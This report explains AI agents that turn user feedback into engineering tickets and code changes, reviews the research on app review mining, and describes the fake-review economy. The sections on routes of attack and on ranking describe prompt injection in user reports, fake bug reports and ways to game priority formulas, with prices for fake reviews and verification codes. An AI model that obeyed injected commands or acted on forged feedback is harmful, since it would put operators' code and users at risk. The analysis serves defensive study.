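# Manipulating AI agents that turn public user feedback into engineering work

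## What are feedback agents, and who can write what they read?

A feedback agent is an AI system that reads what users write about a piece of software and turns it into engineering work. It can read app store reviews, forum posts, social media mentions, survey answers, support conversations or bug reports. It then records a task for the company's engineers, changes the code, or does both. Until recently, employees had to read the feedback, decide which complaints mattered and write them up for programmers. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do the reading and the writing up, and often the programming too. Members of the public write much of what these systems read, so a stranger has a way to influence what a company builds.

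Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. They list their work in a tracker, such as Linear or Jira, where each entry is called a ticket. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, also has a tracker and calls its tickets issues. Triage means sorting incoming reports by type, urgency and owner. A person or an agent proposes a change to the code by opening a pull request, which then waits for review. Marking the pull request as a draft shows that it isn't ready to be merged. Merging it adds the change to the main code, and deploying the code releases it to users. Many teams discuss this work in Slack, a workplace chat program divided into channels.

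### From complaint to code

The work of a feedback agent falls into eight stages:

1. Collect: fetch text from the places where users write.
2. Filter: throw out spam, praise, off-topic remarks and anything outside the agent's remit.
3. Classify: label what remains, for instance as a bug report, a feature request or a question.
4. Group: recognise differently worded complaints as one problem and count them together.
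5. Rank: give each group a priority score, the number that decides which complaint gets attention first.
6. Write the ticket: record the problem in the tracker, usually with links to the complaints behind it.
7. Change the code: find the relevant files, write a fix and open a pull request.
8. Review: decide whether to merge the change. A person, another AI system or both may do this.

Few systems go through all eight in that order. Some stop at the ticket, some filter twice, and some never rank at all.

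Researchers have worked on the early stages for more than a decade under the name app review mining, which means automatically extracting bug reports and feature requests from app store reviews. *Software Change Request in AI-Synthesized Software Evolution* (Nadeem, Shahzad and Majeed, 2026) reviewed 25 such studies from 2015 to 2022. Each tool did part of the job: ARDoc classified reviews, SURF summarised them, ACRM grouped and ranked the concerns in them, and ChangeAdvisor grouped complaints and connected them to an issue tracker. The paper found no definitive evidence that any tool covered the whole process from an app review to an accepted and verified change. All 25 studies predate the current coding agents, so this finding does not describe what companies run today.

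*ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) describes a newer research system that lets users type requests into the software itself, in the form "As a user, I want this, so that I can do that". The system guesses what the user most plausibly means, turns that into testable criteria, writes tests and code, and runs the result in an isolated environment where the user can try it at once. On 72 requests across 18 small projects of 40 to 3,100 lines of code, 89.2% of the first attempts passed. Developers then check and harden the feature before anyone else gets it, and Fahim and Ferrari accept that it may have security weaknesses until then. The system doesn't weigh one user's request against another's, so a single request is enough to get code written.

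### Systems in use

Companies differ in how far they let the process run without a person. The network company Cloudflare automates only the collection and tagging of feedback. Cloudflare's *Cloudspeaker*, an undated page, describes an internal tool that gathers posts every day from the company's own forum, Reddit, X (formerly Twitter), GitHub, Discord and Hacker News. A language model tags each post with the product, the sentiment and the type of post. Product managers browse the results and use them when they set quarterly priorities, and their colleagues handle the tickets and the code.

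On GitHub, triage agents act on individual reports. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes one that starts whenever someone opens an issue. It searches the code and earlier issues, posts a comment and applies labels. The maintainers of Argo CD, an open-source tool for deploying software, use a version that also closes duplicate issues, as Argo CD's *GitHub Agentics Workflows* explains.

OpenAI's Product Feedback Router monitors Slack, support channels and public forums, and produces prioritised tickets and a weekly product summary. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) lists it among the agents that the company's own teams have built. The owner of a workspace agent can require it to ask permission before sensitive steps, such as editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event. OpenAI's examples don't include creating tickets, so it is unclear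 whether a person must approve the Router's tickets.

At Anthropic, the agents also write code. Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding agent, Claude Code, told a conference in June 2026 that Claude had started to come up with features by itself, drawing on GitHub issues, Twitter and Slack. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code...'*, reported that on many mornings Cherny wakes to find pull requests that Claude thought of and has already tested. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code...*, quoted a more tentative line from the same talk, "We're starting to get to the point where it has ideas." Neither account reports how many of those ideas began with an outsider's post, or how many of the pull requests Anthropic merged.

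Anthropic also sells the parts for building such a system. A routine is a saved set of instructions that Claude Code runs on a schedule or whenever another program calls it. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) lists "feedback resolution" as one pattern among early users. A feedback widget on a documentation page sends in a report, and Claude opens a session on the repository with that report and drafts the change. In another example, a routine takes the top bug from Linear at 2 a.m. every day, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. According to Anthropic's manual for the feature, *Automate work with routines*, the calling program passes the report as free text, which the service does not parse, and the session runs without approval prompts. By default, the session can reach every outside service that the routine's owner has connected, including Slack and Linear,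 but it can push code only to branches (separate working copies) whose names mark them as Claude's.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has offered Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a company's Slack channels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reports that 65% of its product team's code comes from the internal version. That figure covers every kind of task, including those that employees think up, so it doesn't show how much of the code starts with user feedback, though some of it probably does. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu described telling Claude Tag to watch a channel, propose a fix for every bug report in it and notify the engineer who last touched that code. In the same conversation, her colleague Thariq Shihipar warned companies against building their own Slack bots and gave the example of a feedback agent,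 a bot that reads a channel where a company's users can leave comments.

Final code review is becoming more automated. According to Lichtenberg, in June Claude reviewed the code at Anthropic and a human still approved it. In July Wu told Willison that people still check every critical change to the core of Claude Code by hand, but that changes to its outer layers increasingly get only automated review.

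Rondo Club, an app that a local football club uses to manage its members, requires human approval before its coding agent starts work, according to a post by its only developer on joost.blog. Any logged-in user can file a bug report or feature request, which an administrator must approve. After that, the process can run without a human. A script picks up approved reports every five minutes, Claude Code writes the change, GitHub's Copilot reviews it, and the script merges and deploys it if the review comes back clean. Changes that the agent does not judge safe after review go to the developer. He calls the approval step important because without it anyone with a login could, in effect, get the agent to put code of their choosing into the app. When the agent asks a user a question, the reply also needs approval before the agent sees it.

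### Brex's three agents

The fullest public description of a company's feedback agent comes from Brex, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Its undated *How we built an agent that turns customer feedback into shipped fixes* describes a system of three agents that run one after another to fix small annoyances in the interface, such as a stale tooltip or a keyboard shortcut that fails in one window.

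Mine collects complaints by searching the connected sources for set keywords and for phrases that express irritation, such as "every time I have to". It strips personal information, separates small annoyances from bug reports and feature requests, and rewrites each complaint as a standard description of the underlying problem. Complaints with the same description count as one problem. Mine then discards problems the system already tracks. On its first run, it can search six months of history.

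Synthesize filters the candidates again, more strictly, using six criteria. Four restrict the change itself, regardless of who asked for it. The change must touch only the frontend (the part of the program that users see and click), carry low risk, take one person at most two days, and alter something that already exists rather than add a feature. The other two criteria concern the complaint. The interaction must be frequent or the subject of explicit complaints, and at least two independent sources must confirm the problem. How hard it would be for a dishonest person to supply the second source is a separate question. Synthesize also looks in the code to see whether the problem still exists, a check that doesn't depend on what anyone says.

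For each remaining problem, Synthesize writes a ticket in Linear with the standard description, links to the evidence, notes for whoever makes the fix, and a priority score based on how recent and frequent the complaints are. A block of metadata at the bottom, meant for the agents, records which sources contributed, when the problem first and last appeared, and a fingerprint that later runs use to identify it. This block serves as the agents' memory between runs, and according to Brex it is invisible to anyone triaging the backlog.

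Fix takes a ticket, finds the relevant code and opens a draft pull request. It can run on a schedule, on a person's command, or as soon as a new ticket appears. A human reviewer then merges, adjusts or closes the change. Brex reports 71 candidates from the first two days, of which 33 had shipped or were in review or in progress. Brex doesn't say how many of the 33 had shipped, so the number of finished fixes could be much lower. It also doesn't say how many proposals reviewers rejected.

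Most of what these agents read is not public. The six tools that Brex names hold tickets, Slack messages, call transcripts, internal documents, research interviews and surveys. None is an open forum, though one, Glean, also searches other connected sources that Brex doesn't name. An outsider would generally have to become a customer, or at least take part in a survey or call, for Mine to read anything from them.

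### Who can write to each channel

That makes Brex's position quite different from Cloudflare's or OpenAI's, because the channels differ in who can put text into them. On a public GitHub repository, anyone with an account can open an issue by default. GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced a setting that limits this to people with write access to the code, but administrators have to switch it on, as Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) pointed out. App stores are slightly more restrictive. In September 2008, Apple began requiring reviewers to have downloaded the app, after complaints about reviews from people who had never used it, according to MacRumors' *App Store Customer Reviews Now Require Purchase* (2008). Google has the same rule for its Play Store, though downloading a free app proves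 very little about the person.

Claude Tag is near the closed end. Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread* says that by default anyone in a company's Slack workspace can give Claude Tag work in a channel. Anthropic excludes channels shared with another company.

| Who can write | Typical channels | Systems that read such channels |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Feedback widgets without a login, support email addresses | Routines, if the operator connects an open widget |
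| Any account holder | GitHub issues, Reddit, X, Discord, Hacker News, public forums | CloudSpeaker, Product Feedback Router, GitHub's triage agent, Claude Code by Cherny's account |
| Any account holder who has downloaded the app | App Store and Google Play reviews | The older review-mining tools |
| Verified customers | In-app forms behind a login, support conversations, customer calls, surveys | Rondo Club, Brex |
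| Staff | Internal Slack channels, trackers, internal documents | Claude Tag, Brex |

Text can move from one row to another. A support worker might paste a customer's email into Slack, a call transcript might be saved to a shared folder, or a web form might post its contents to an internal channel. In each case, an outsider's words arrive through a channel that only staff can write to, as in Shihipar's example of the feedback channel. An operator would need to know the text's provenance, meaning who wrote it and through which channel it arrived.

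### Routes of attack and aims

Someone can misuse a feedback agent in three ways. One is to submit false evidence, meaning reports that contain no instruction to the agent but misstate what users experience or want, such as a batch of reviews about a crash that never happened. Researchers use the term "opinion spam" for reviews or comments written to mislead readers about a product. Astroturfing is a coordinated campaign that passes for the independent opinions of many people. If one party controls all the accounts behind the campaign, they are called Sybil accounts.

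Embedded instructions, usually called prompt injection, are commands that somebody has placed inside a user's report. A language model receives both the report and its operator's directions as text, and it may follow a command in the report. The remaining route is a harmful request, which can be truthful and open. A user might ask an app to stop signing people out because logging in is tedious, and an agent that makes this change may leave accounts open on shared computers. An attacker can also combine the routes, for instance by having many accounts make the same harmful request.

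As for what an attacker would want, four aims cover most cases:

- Cause a change, such as the removal of a feature that a competitor dislikes or the weakening of a security check.
- Block a fix. Someone who profits from a bug would like its ticket to rank low, or an agent to close it as a duplicate.
- Waste effort, by filling the queue with reports that people or agents must work through. GitHub gave a version of this problem, mostly without any malice in it, as its reason for limiting contributions: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not," in a line that Visual Studio Magazine quoted.
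- Steal secrets. A coding agent can usually read private code, and Anthropic's manual lets operators give a routine passwords and access keys for other services.

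## How do these systems decide which complaints deserve work?

A feedback agent can act on only a fraction of what it reads, so anyone who wants to steer it needs to know how it chooses. Companies publish little about this. Brex, for instance, discloses only that its priority score depends on how recent and how frequent the complaints are. Researchers in app review mining have been more open, and at least one team has published its full ranking formula. Most of their systems are older and simpler than the agents companies now run, so they are at best a guide to what those agents probably respond to.

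The research concentrates on filtering, classifying, grouping and ranking feedback. To score filtering and classifying, researchers have people label a sample of reviews by hand and compare the program's labels with theirs. Suppose the program marks 100 reviews as bug reports and the labelers agree on 80 of them. Its precision is 80%. If the labelers found 160 bug reports in the sample, the program caught half of them, so its recall is 50%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 62% in this example. It is low whenever precision or recall is low.

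The programs that read feedback only classify what kind of text it is. They don't check whether the bug exists, so labeling a well-written account of an imaginary crash as a bug report counts as a correct answer.

### Separating complaints from noise

The first task is to filter raw reviews into a shorter list. *AR-Miner* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2014) splits each review into sentences and uses a trained classifier to keep the ones that could help a developer. About 35% of the sentences in its sample from four Android apps qualified. A complaint gets through this stage by being specific. For example, "None of the pictures will load in my news feed" counts as informative, but "Bad game this is not working on my phone" doesn't because it is too general to act on.

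AR-Miner's filter reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the app. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team trained 50 versions for each app and kept the one that did best on the test data. Still, the team estimated that AR-Miner cut the time needed to find the useful material in 2,000 sentences about Facebook's app from 7.4 hours by hand to half an hour.

Language models have since improved on this. Ghosh, Pargaonkar and Eisty (2024), in *Exploring Requirements Elicitation from App Store User Reviews Using Large Language Models*, trained three of them on about 3,200 Google Play reviews that they had labelled as useful or not useful. Useful reviews again had to be specific, such as bug reports or feature suggestions, which ruled out generic praise and outbursts of anger. The best model, Google's BERT, reached an F1 of 92.39%. However, the dataset was built so that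 half of its reviews were useful, compared with only about a third of AR-Miner's sentences. If a larger share of the incoming reviews were useless, the same error rate would leave a larger share of useless reviews among those the filter keeps.

### Sorting by type

A classifier gives each review one or more labels. Maalej, Kurtanović and colleagues (2016), in *On the automatic classification of app reviews*, had students label 4,400 reviews from Apple's and Google's app stores as bug reports, feature requests, accounts of using the app, or reviews that only put the star rating into words. The simplest method, searching for listed keywords, reached an F1 of 0.33 on bug reports. A classifier that used single words, word pairs, the star rating and verb tense reached 0.88 on bug reports and 0.85 on feature requests.

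The study also lists the most informative features for each type of review in one of its classifiers. For bug reports, they include a one-star rating, a two-star rating and the word pairs "please fix", "last update" and "every time". A classifier that used only the star rating caught 82% of the bug reports, though 36% of the reviews it marked as bug reports were something else. A one-star review that blames the latest update is therefore likely to be classified as a bug report, whether or not anything broke.

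*Listening to the Crowd for the Release Planning of Mobile Apps* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2017) presented CLAP, a web tool that helps developers decide what to put into an app's next version. It sorts reviews into seven types, including security problems, slow performance and battery drain. Its average F1 was 86% on 3,000 hand-labelled reviews from 705 Android apps.

CLAP's mistakes show how much its sorting depends on phrasing. It mistook "Excellent set of features added in this release" for a request for new features. It put "Time wasted trying to send a new message" in the leftover category, though human readers had recognised it as a useful complaint. CLAP did worse on security reports than on most other kinds, recognising 33 of the 50 in the sample and putting nine in the leftover category. Fifty reports is a small sample, but the result suggests that a genuine security warning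 in unusual words can get lost at this stage even without an attacker.

Scores like these also tend to drop on new sets of reviews. *Can GitHub Issues Help in App Review Classifications?* (Abedini and Heydarnoori, 2023) cites an earlier finding that classifiers trained on the existing labelled collections do poorly on new ones. When Scalabrino and colleagues tried CLAP on 500 Spanish, Italian and French reviews machine-translated into English, its F1 fell to about 50%. Many reviews also don't fit a single label. *Analyzing and Automatically Labelling the Types of User Issues* covers 20 apps in which up to 30% of reviews raised several types of issue. Its classifier, which could attach several labels, had a precision of 66% and a recall of 65%.

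A general-purpose language model can sort feedback without special training. *From Community Forums to Issue Trackers* (K C and Bokaei Hosseini, 2026) studied Moodle, an open-source platform for online courses. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a definition of a feature request and had it judge 24,070 posts from Moodle's forums. One of them checked 1,528 of the answers and found 94.63% correct. High accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a model is good at recognizing feature requests. If nine posts in ten were not feature requests, a program that always answered "no" would score 90%. GPT-4o saw only the title and text of each post, so nothing about the author could affect its answer.

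### Grouping reports of the same problem

These systems group labelled complaints into sets that should each describe one problem. A set's size usually counts toward its ranking, so a complaint gets higher priority when it is grouped with many others.

AR-Miner used a topic model, a statistical method that treats each group of words that tend to occur together as a topic. A sentence can belong to several topics, so "Just add emojis and more themes" counts as half a complaint about emojis and half about themes. Topic modeling was AR-Miner's weakest stage. When Chen and colleagues picked out one topic by hand for each of the four apps and checked how well the program recovered it, F1 ranged from 0.42 to 0.66.

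CLAP scores the similarity of two reviews from 0 to 1, based on the words they share. It links any two that score at least 0.4, and two linked reviews are enough to make a group. Another review joins if it is close enough to one member, even if it has little in common with the rest. Three professional developers sorted the same reviews by hand, and Scalabrino and colleagues measured how many moves and merges it would take to turn CLAP's groups into the developers' groups. On a scale where 100% means identical, CLAP scored 75% for bug reports and 83% for feature requests. The researchers' own reconstruction of AR-Miner scored 55% and 43%.

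CLAP was cautious about grouping reviews. It left more of them ungrouped than the developers did, because people described the same bug in different words. Honest complaints may therefore be split up and undercounted, while near-copies of a single text are sure to be grouped together.

Newer systems compare meaning instead of shared words. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Bridging User Feedback and System Diagnosis* (2025) describes a system that reproduces performance problems from reviews. It starts from one review and looks up the most similar reviews of the same app version. A language model then keeps only those that share the first review's symptom, trigger or affected feature, or that add clues for reproducing the fault. The system combines the remaining reviews into one fuller report, which it uses to decide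 what to try in the app. Naming the current version and repeating the details of how the problem arises therefore both help a review count as support for another.

However, language models don't always recognise repetition. *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral 7B Instruct on turning app reviews into user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants, written so that a team can add them to its task list. The models often produced overlapping stories from similar reviews. Unless a later step merges them, a complaint that several people posted can appear on the list several times.

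In *Automatically Augmenting GitHub Issues with Informative User Reviews*, Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues (2025) describe a program that works in the other direction, starting from an issue already in the tracker and looking for the app store reviews closest to it in meaning. They ran it on 37,807 issues and 752,675 reviews from 19 open-source Android apps, and took the five best matches for each issue. Two people assessed the matches for 400 of the issues, 2,000 reviews in all, and a third settled the worst disagreements.

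The program was good at finding reviews on the same subject as an issue. Of the matches with a similarity above 85%, 88% closely concerned the problem in the issue. It was much worse at finding reviews that told developers something new. Two readers judged that only 69 of the 2,000 (3.5%) did so. Pilone and colleagues looked for the similarity cut-off that best picked out those informative reviews. The best was 81.6%, with an F1 score of just 0.2. It would attach 7,287 reviews to 3,017 issues, about 8% of the total.

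In one example from Pilone and colleagues, users had reported that the Brave browser crashed when they tapped a search bar, and the issue was closed after a long period without activity. Four months later, a review matched to that issue said the crashes continued even after a reinstallation. Pilone and colleagues argue that developers could infer from the review that the bug was still there, which is a sound inference if the reviewer was telling the truth. They also propose that a fully automatic version of their approach could add matching reviews directly to the GitHub issue. Text from anyone who has downloaded the app would then appear where developers, and now coding agents, look for instructions about what to fix.

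### Ranking the groups

Ranking takes in the groups and puts out an order, or a simple division into high and low priority. AR-Miner's formula for the score of a group g is a weighted sum:

**GroupScore(g) = w₁ × Volume(g) + w₂ × TimeSeries(g) + w₃ × AvgRating(g)**

The three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Whoever runs the system sets them. The terms work as follows:

- Volume(g) is the number of sentences about the topic. A sentence that is only half about it adds 0.5.
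- TimeSeries(g) measures freshness. The program divides the time under study into equal periods, numbered from 1 for the oldest, and works out what share of each period's sentences concerned the topic. The term is the average period number, weighted by those shares. With ten periods, a topic that held steady throughout gets 5.5, and one that came up only in the last period gets 10.
- AvgRating(g) is 1 divided by the average star rating of the sentences in the group. A group of one-star complaints gets 1, and a group of five-star suggestions gets 0.2.

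Chen and colleagues define the final score as a number between 0 and 1, so the program must put the terms on a common scale before adding them. They don't explain how it does this.

The researchers tested AR-Miner's ranking formula on SwiftKey, a keyboard app whose makers ran a public forum where users voted on suggestions. The weights were 0.85 for volume, 0 for freshness and 0.15 for rating. Seven of the forum's ten most popular suggestions were among AR-Miner's top ten topics. The order matched less well, scoring 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The forum ranked suggestions by number of votes, so the test favoured a formula that relies mainly on counting. The result shows that AR-Miner can find popular topics in the reviews, but these may not be the most important ones.

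The choice of weights can affect a topic's rank more than anything users write. Requests for more keyboard themes ranked first out of 22 topics under the weights above. They ranked last when Chen and colleagues used star rating alone, because the users who made them were mostly satisfied. They ranked 18th by freshness alone.

Two details of AR-Miner's design make its ranking easier to manipulate, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The program counts sentences, so a reviewer who makes the same complaint in three sentences can add three times as much to its volume as one who makes it once. It also uses only the text, rating and date of a review, so it can't distinguish ten people from one person posting ten times. The number of fake reports needed to change such a ranking therefore depends mostly on the size of the groups of genuine complaints.

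Within each group, a second score determines which sentences a developer sees first. A sentence's score rises with the number of near-copies, which the program finds by checking how many words two sentences share. The program merges the copies into one entry with the lowest rating and latest date among them, so a single new one-star copy makes an old, mild complaint look recent and serious.

CLAP learns which complaints to prioritize from the record of those developers dealt with in earlier releases, rather than using a fixed formula. It uses four facts about each group of reviews: the number of reviews, their average rating, the gap between that rating and the app's overall rating, and the number of different phone models the reviewers used, which Google Play reports to developers. Many reviews, low ratings and a wide range of phones make a group more likely to get high priority. CLAP doesn't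 use review dates, so neither of these two evaluations shows that recency, which Brex uses, improves a ranking.

In a test on reviews of 14 apps, CLAP correctly sorted 90% of the groups of bug reports and 91% of the groups of feature requests into high and low priority. Calling every group low priority would have been right about 87% of the time, because developers had acted on only 27 of the 200 groups in the next release. A fairer measure is how often a system ranks a group that developers acted on above one that they ignored. CLAP and the reconstructed AR-Miner both scored 0.87 on this measure, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

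CLAP's clearest success was a group of complaints from 141 eBay users on nine phone models who couldn't see feedback about sellers. They gave the app an average of 2.2 stars, 1.9 below its overall average, and eBay fixed the fault in the next version. One of CLAP's failures involved a user who gave a small web browser five stars and asked for search suggestions. CLAP rated the request low priority, but the developers built the feature anyway.

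Giuseppe Socci, a project manager who tried the tool, explained why that happens. He had often carried out a single satisfied user's request, such as changing the colour of some buttons, because it took only a few hours. He wanted CLAP to consider how much work a change would take. A complaint needs little support when the change is quick to make, and coding agents are making many changes quicker.

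Developers can also mark the groups they intend to deal with, and CLAP adjusts its later rankings to match. If they accept a false complaint, its features then count toward importance in those rankings.

### Do developers act on reviews?

The best-known evidence comes from Palomba and colleagues, who built a tool called CRISTAL to trace reviews to later work on an app. As Pilone and colleagues describe it, CRISTAL matches informative reviews with issues and code changes by comparing their dates and wording. In the 100 Android apps Palomba and colleagues studied, developers had addressed about half of the informative reviews on average, and ratings rose significantly for apps whose developers addressed such reviews. More than 75% of the developers the team interviewed said they took reviews into account often or very often.

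Developers thus have a commercial reason to consider reviews, and an attacker has some reason to expect theirs to be considered. The evidence for cause and effect is weaker, because a code change that resembles an earlier review may have come from the team's own testing, and a team that attends to reviews may also be improving its app in other ways. CLAP's data look less encouraging, with developers acting on 27 of 200 groups of reviews, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the other, which counts single reviews. Many of CLAP's groups held only one review, and the study checked only the next release.

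It can be hard to trace a piece of work back to a user. Moodle, for example, encourages people to discuss an idea in the forum before they file it in the tracker. But K C and Bokaei Hosseini found that only 818 of the tracker's 23,169 feature requests, about 3.5%, had a working link to a forum discussion in their description. Developers had written 52.8% of the requests. Some of the unlinked requests may well have started in the forum, but the tracker doesn't record which ones, and a developer who doubted one would often have no original post to check. Brex's agent does better because it links each ticket to its evidence.

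### Fake reviews in these studies

None of these evaluations tests the system on reviews written to mislead it. Chen and colleagues note that "non-informative" does not mean "spam". They write that their filter can remove some spam, but "our major objective is to rank the 'informative' user reviews for app developers". CLAP has no step that checks whether a review is genuine. Maalej and colleagues had students choose among four labels, none of which was "fake". Pilone and colleagues asked their readers whether a review was relevant and informative, and a fabricated review can easily be both.

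Ghosh and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem. They write that "it is vital to detect false reviews to elicit insightful requirements", and they suggest that language models could detect suspicious wording and patterns of activity. But their labels only distinguish useful reviews from useless ones. A detailed but invented bug report would have been labeled useful, and the model would have learned to accept others like it. This has probably happened already, because most of these systems learned from public app store reviews, some of which are fake.

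## Where does fake feedback come from, and what does it cost?

App developers buy many of the fake reviews in app stores, and a trade has grown up to supply them. Martens and Maalej (2019), in *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores*, investigated this trade in 2017, partly by posing as customers. The prices they found are old, but the study is a good place to start because it covers the sellers, the reviewers, the reviews and a detector for fake reviews.

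Under one definition, a review is fake if somebody requested it and rewarded the writer, whether or not it is true. This includes paid praise from a user who really likes the app, but not a review in which a competitor invents a crash without being paid to.

### Buying reviews in 2017

Martens and Maalej searched Google for 39 phrases, such as "buy app reviews", and found 43 sellers. Thirty-four sold reviews for money. The other nine ran exchange portals, where a developer earns a credit for each review of someone else's app and spends it on a review of their own. Some portals also let other people sign up as reviewers, who typically earn $0.20 to $1.50 per review.

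The researchers then emailed the sellers, posing as a company that wanted praise for its own apps and negative reviews for its competitors'. Eleven of the 34 paid sellers replied, though not to every question. All 11 sold praise, and six also sold negative reviews. Of those who answered, seven out of eight would post text the buyer had written, and five out of ten promised to replace any review the store deleted. All of them claimed that people, not programs, wrote their reviews.

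On average, sellers asked $3.41 to $4.24 for an App Store review and $1.73 to $2.14 for a Google Play review, depending on factors such as order size. Prices went as high as $10 per review. A star rating without text cost $1.50 to $2.00 on the App Store and about $0.80 on Google Play, and an install cost about $0.50 on the App Store and $0.35 on Google Play. Martens and Maalej thought these prices were rather high, given that $4 could buy 10,000 Twitter followers, and suggested that reviews cost more because people had to write and post them by hand.

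Reviewers could follow the portals' rules while knowing little about an app. Seven of the nine portals made reviewers install it, which also satisfies the stores' own download requirement. Only two required them to use it, one for four minutes and the other for ten. Several rules were meant to avoid suspicion. One portal limited its reviewers to ten apps a day, told them to vary their ratings between three and five stars, and had them download other apps at random without reviewing them.

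### How the fakes differed

One portal asked reviewers to upload screenshots as proof of their work, and the screenshots were publicly accessible. Martens and Maalej collected 60,411 reviews from the screenshots and another 20 by asking sellers for samples. They matched 8,607 of these to reviews still in Apple's US store. Apple did not necessarily catch the other 86%, since some weren't in English and others may have gone to another country's store or never been posted.

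They compared the matched reviews, and the 721 accounts that posted them, with 62.6 million reviews from the same store. That larger set certainly also contains fakes, but nobody knows how many.

| | Fake reviews | App Store sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per account | 29.9 | 2.5 |
| Accounts with only one review | 5.4% | 53.1% |
| Average time between an account's reviews | 79 days | 329 days |
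| Time from an account's first review to its last | 622 days | 331 days |
| Five-star reviews | 70% | 65% |
| One-star reviews | 0.6% | 10% |
| Median length | 111 characters | 63 characters |

The fake reviews were longer than ordinary ones, probably because many portals set a minimum length. Ordinary apps got most of their reviews on the day of an update, while reviews of the apps with fakes peaked 11 days later, perhaps because the sellers needed time to find reviewers. Among the most common word pairs, "please fix" and "keeps crashing" appeared only in the App Store sample, but "would like" and "wish could" appeared in both samples.

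Paid praise can therefore contain feature requests. Martens and Maalej ran an earlier review classifier by Maalej and colleagues on 8,000 fake and 8,000 ordinary reviews. It labelled 521 of the fake reviews as feature requests and 362 as bug reports, compared with 921 and 1,297 of the ordinary ones. One fake four-star review asked for an animation when scrolling through the weekly progress bars. The reviewer may have wanted this, or may have made it up because the rules demanded more than praise. A feedback agent would count the request either way, even though whoever paid for the review wanted only the rating.

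### The classifier

Martens and Maalej also built a program to detect fake reviews. It uses 15 numbers: the length of the review; the app's total reviews and mix of ratings; and the account's total reviews, mix of ratings, frequency and period of activity. It ignores the wording because sellers let buyers choose it. The best of the seven methods they tried was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

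They first tested it on equal numbers of fake and ordinary reviews. The base rate, the share of reviews that are fake before any detector removes some, is probably much lower than half in practice. Other review sites put it at 10% to 15%. So they mixed the same 8,000 fakes with more and more ordinary reviews, up to about eight million.

| Share of fakes in the mix | Fakes caught (recall) | Flagged reviews that were fake (precision) |
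|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 75.6% | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 56.0% | 96.2% |

The classifier missed a larger share of the fakes when fakes were rarer. Even these scores may be too high. The matched fakes came from only 721 accounts, about 12 reviews each, and many of the 15 numbers are identical for every review from the same account. The paper doesn't mention keeping each account's reviews together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the classifier may partly have been recognising accounts it had already seen. Nearly all of the fakes also came from one portal.

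When Martens and Maalej ran the classifier on the full App Store sample, it flagged 22.2 million reviews, or 35.5%, as fake. They call this only a first indication, but even that is hard to accept. The ordinary reviews in their tests were a random sample of the same 62.6 million, and judging by the scores on the test set with equal numbers of fake and ordinary reviews, the classifier flagged under 3% of them. The paper doesn't explain why the share is more than ten times as high in the full set.

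### Praise, attacks and false bug reports

Most buyers of fake reviews want praise for their own product. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) monitored Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. From March to October 2020, they found about 23 groups on an average day, with a combined total of roughly 13,000 new requests a day. Every seller they observed was buying positive reviews. Typically, the reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded them through PayPal, sometimes adding a commission.

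He et al. suggest two reasons why nobody was buying attacks on rivals. The attacker would have to pay the full price of the rival's product for each review, and customers put off by the review might go to another competitor. Neither obstacle protects apps from false feedback, because most apps are free to download and someone who wants a feature removed or a fix delayed doesn't need to win customers. Attacks on apps do happen. Martens and Maalej mention thousands of fake negative reviews of CNN's app in 2018, and Google reports that the spam it blocked on its Play Store in 2025 included reviews meant to lower ratings.

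A false bug report is harder to write than a one-star attack, which works through the app's average rating, so its wording hardly matters. The report needs a believable fault, the right app version, and details that agree with the other reports without repeating them word for word. The buyer would have to supply all this. In 2017 most of the sellers who answered accepted ready-made text, so they would have posted such a report, but the study contains no example of anyone ordering one. Martens and Maalej only warn that competitors could report false issues and waste developers' time.

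Their findings on how to buy reviews should therefore apply to false bug reports too, but those on stars and wording probably don't. The stars and wording reflect what review buyers wanted in 2017, and invented crash reports would look much more like ordinary complaints. If the attacker hired the same pool of reviewers, their accounts would still be unusually busy. An attacker could avoid this by registering new accounts and using each one only once. More than half of ordinary reviewers also use their accounts only once.

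### Prices since 2025

Reviews still seem to cost a few dollars each. One seller's undated price page lists app reviews at $3.50 each, or $2.80 with the largest discount, and the minimum order is ten. These prices are close to the averages from 2017, though a single price list can't show a trend.

On social media and forums, an attacker needs accounts more than reviewers. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they activate a new account. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them, which allows one person to open many accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, presented an index of the daily prices of such codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025:

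| Country | Average price per code | Platform | Average price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | LinkedIn, TikTok | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

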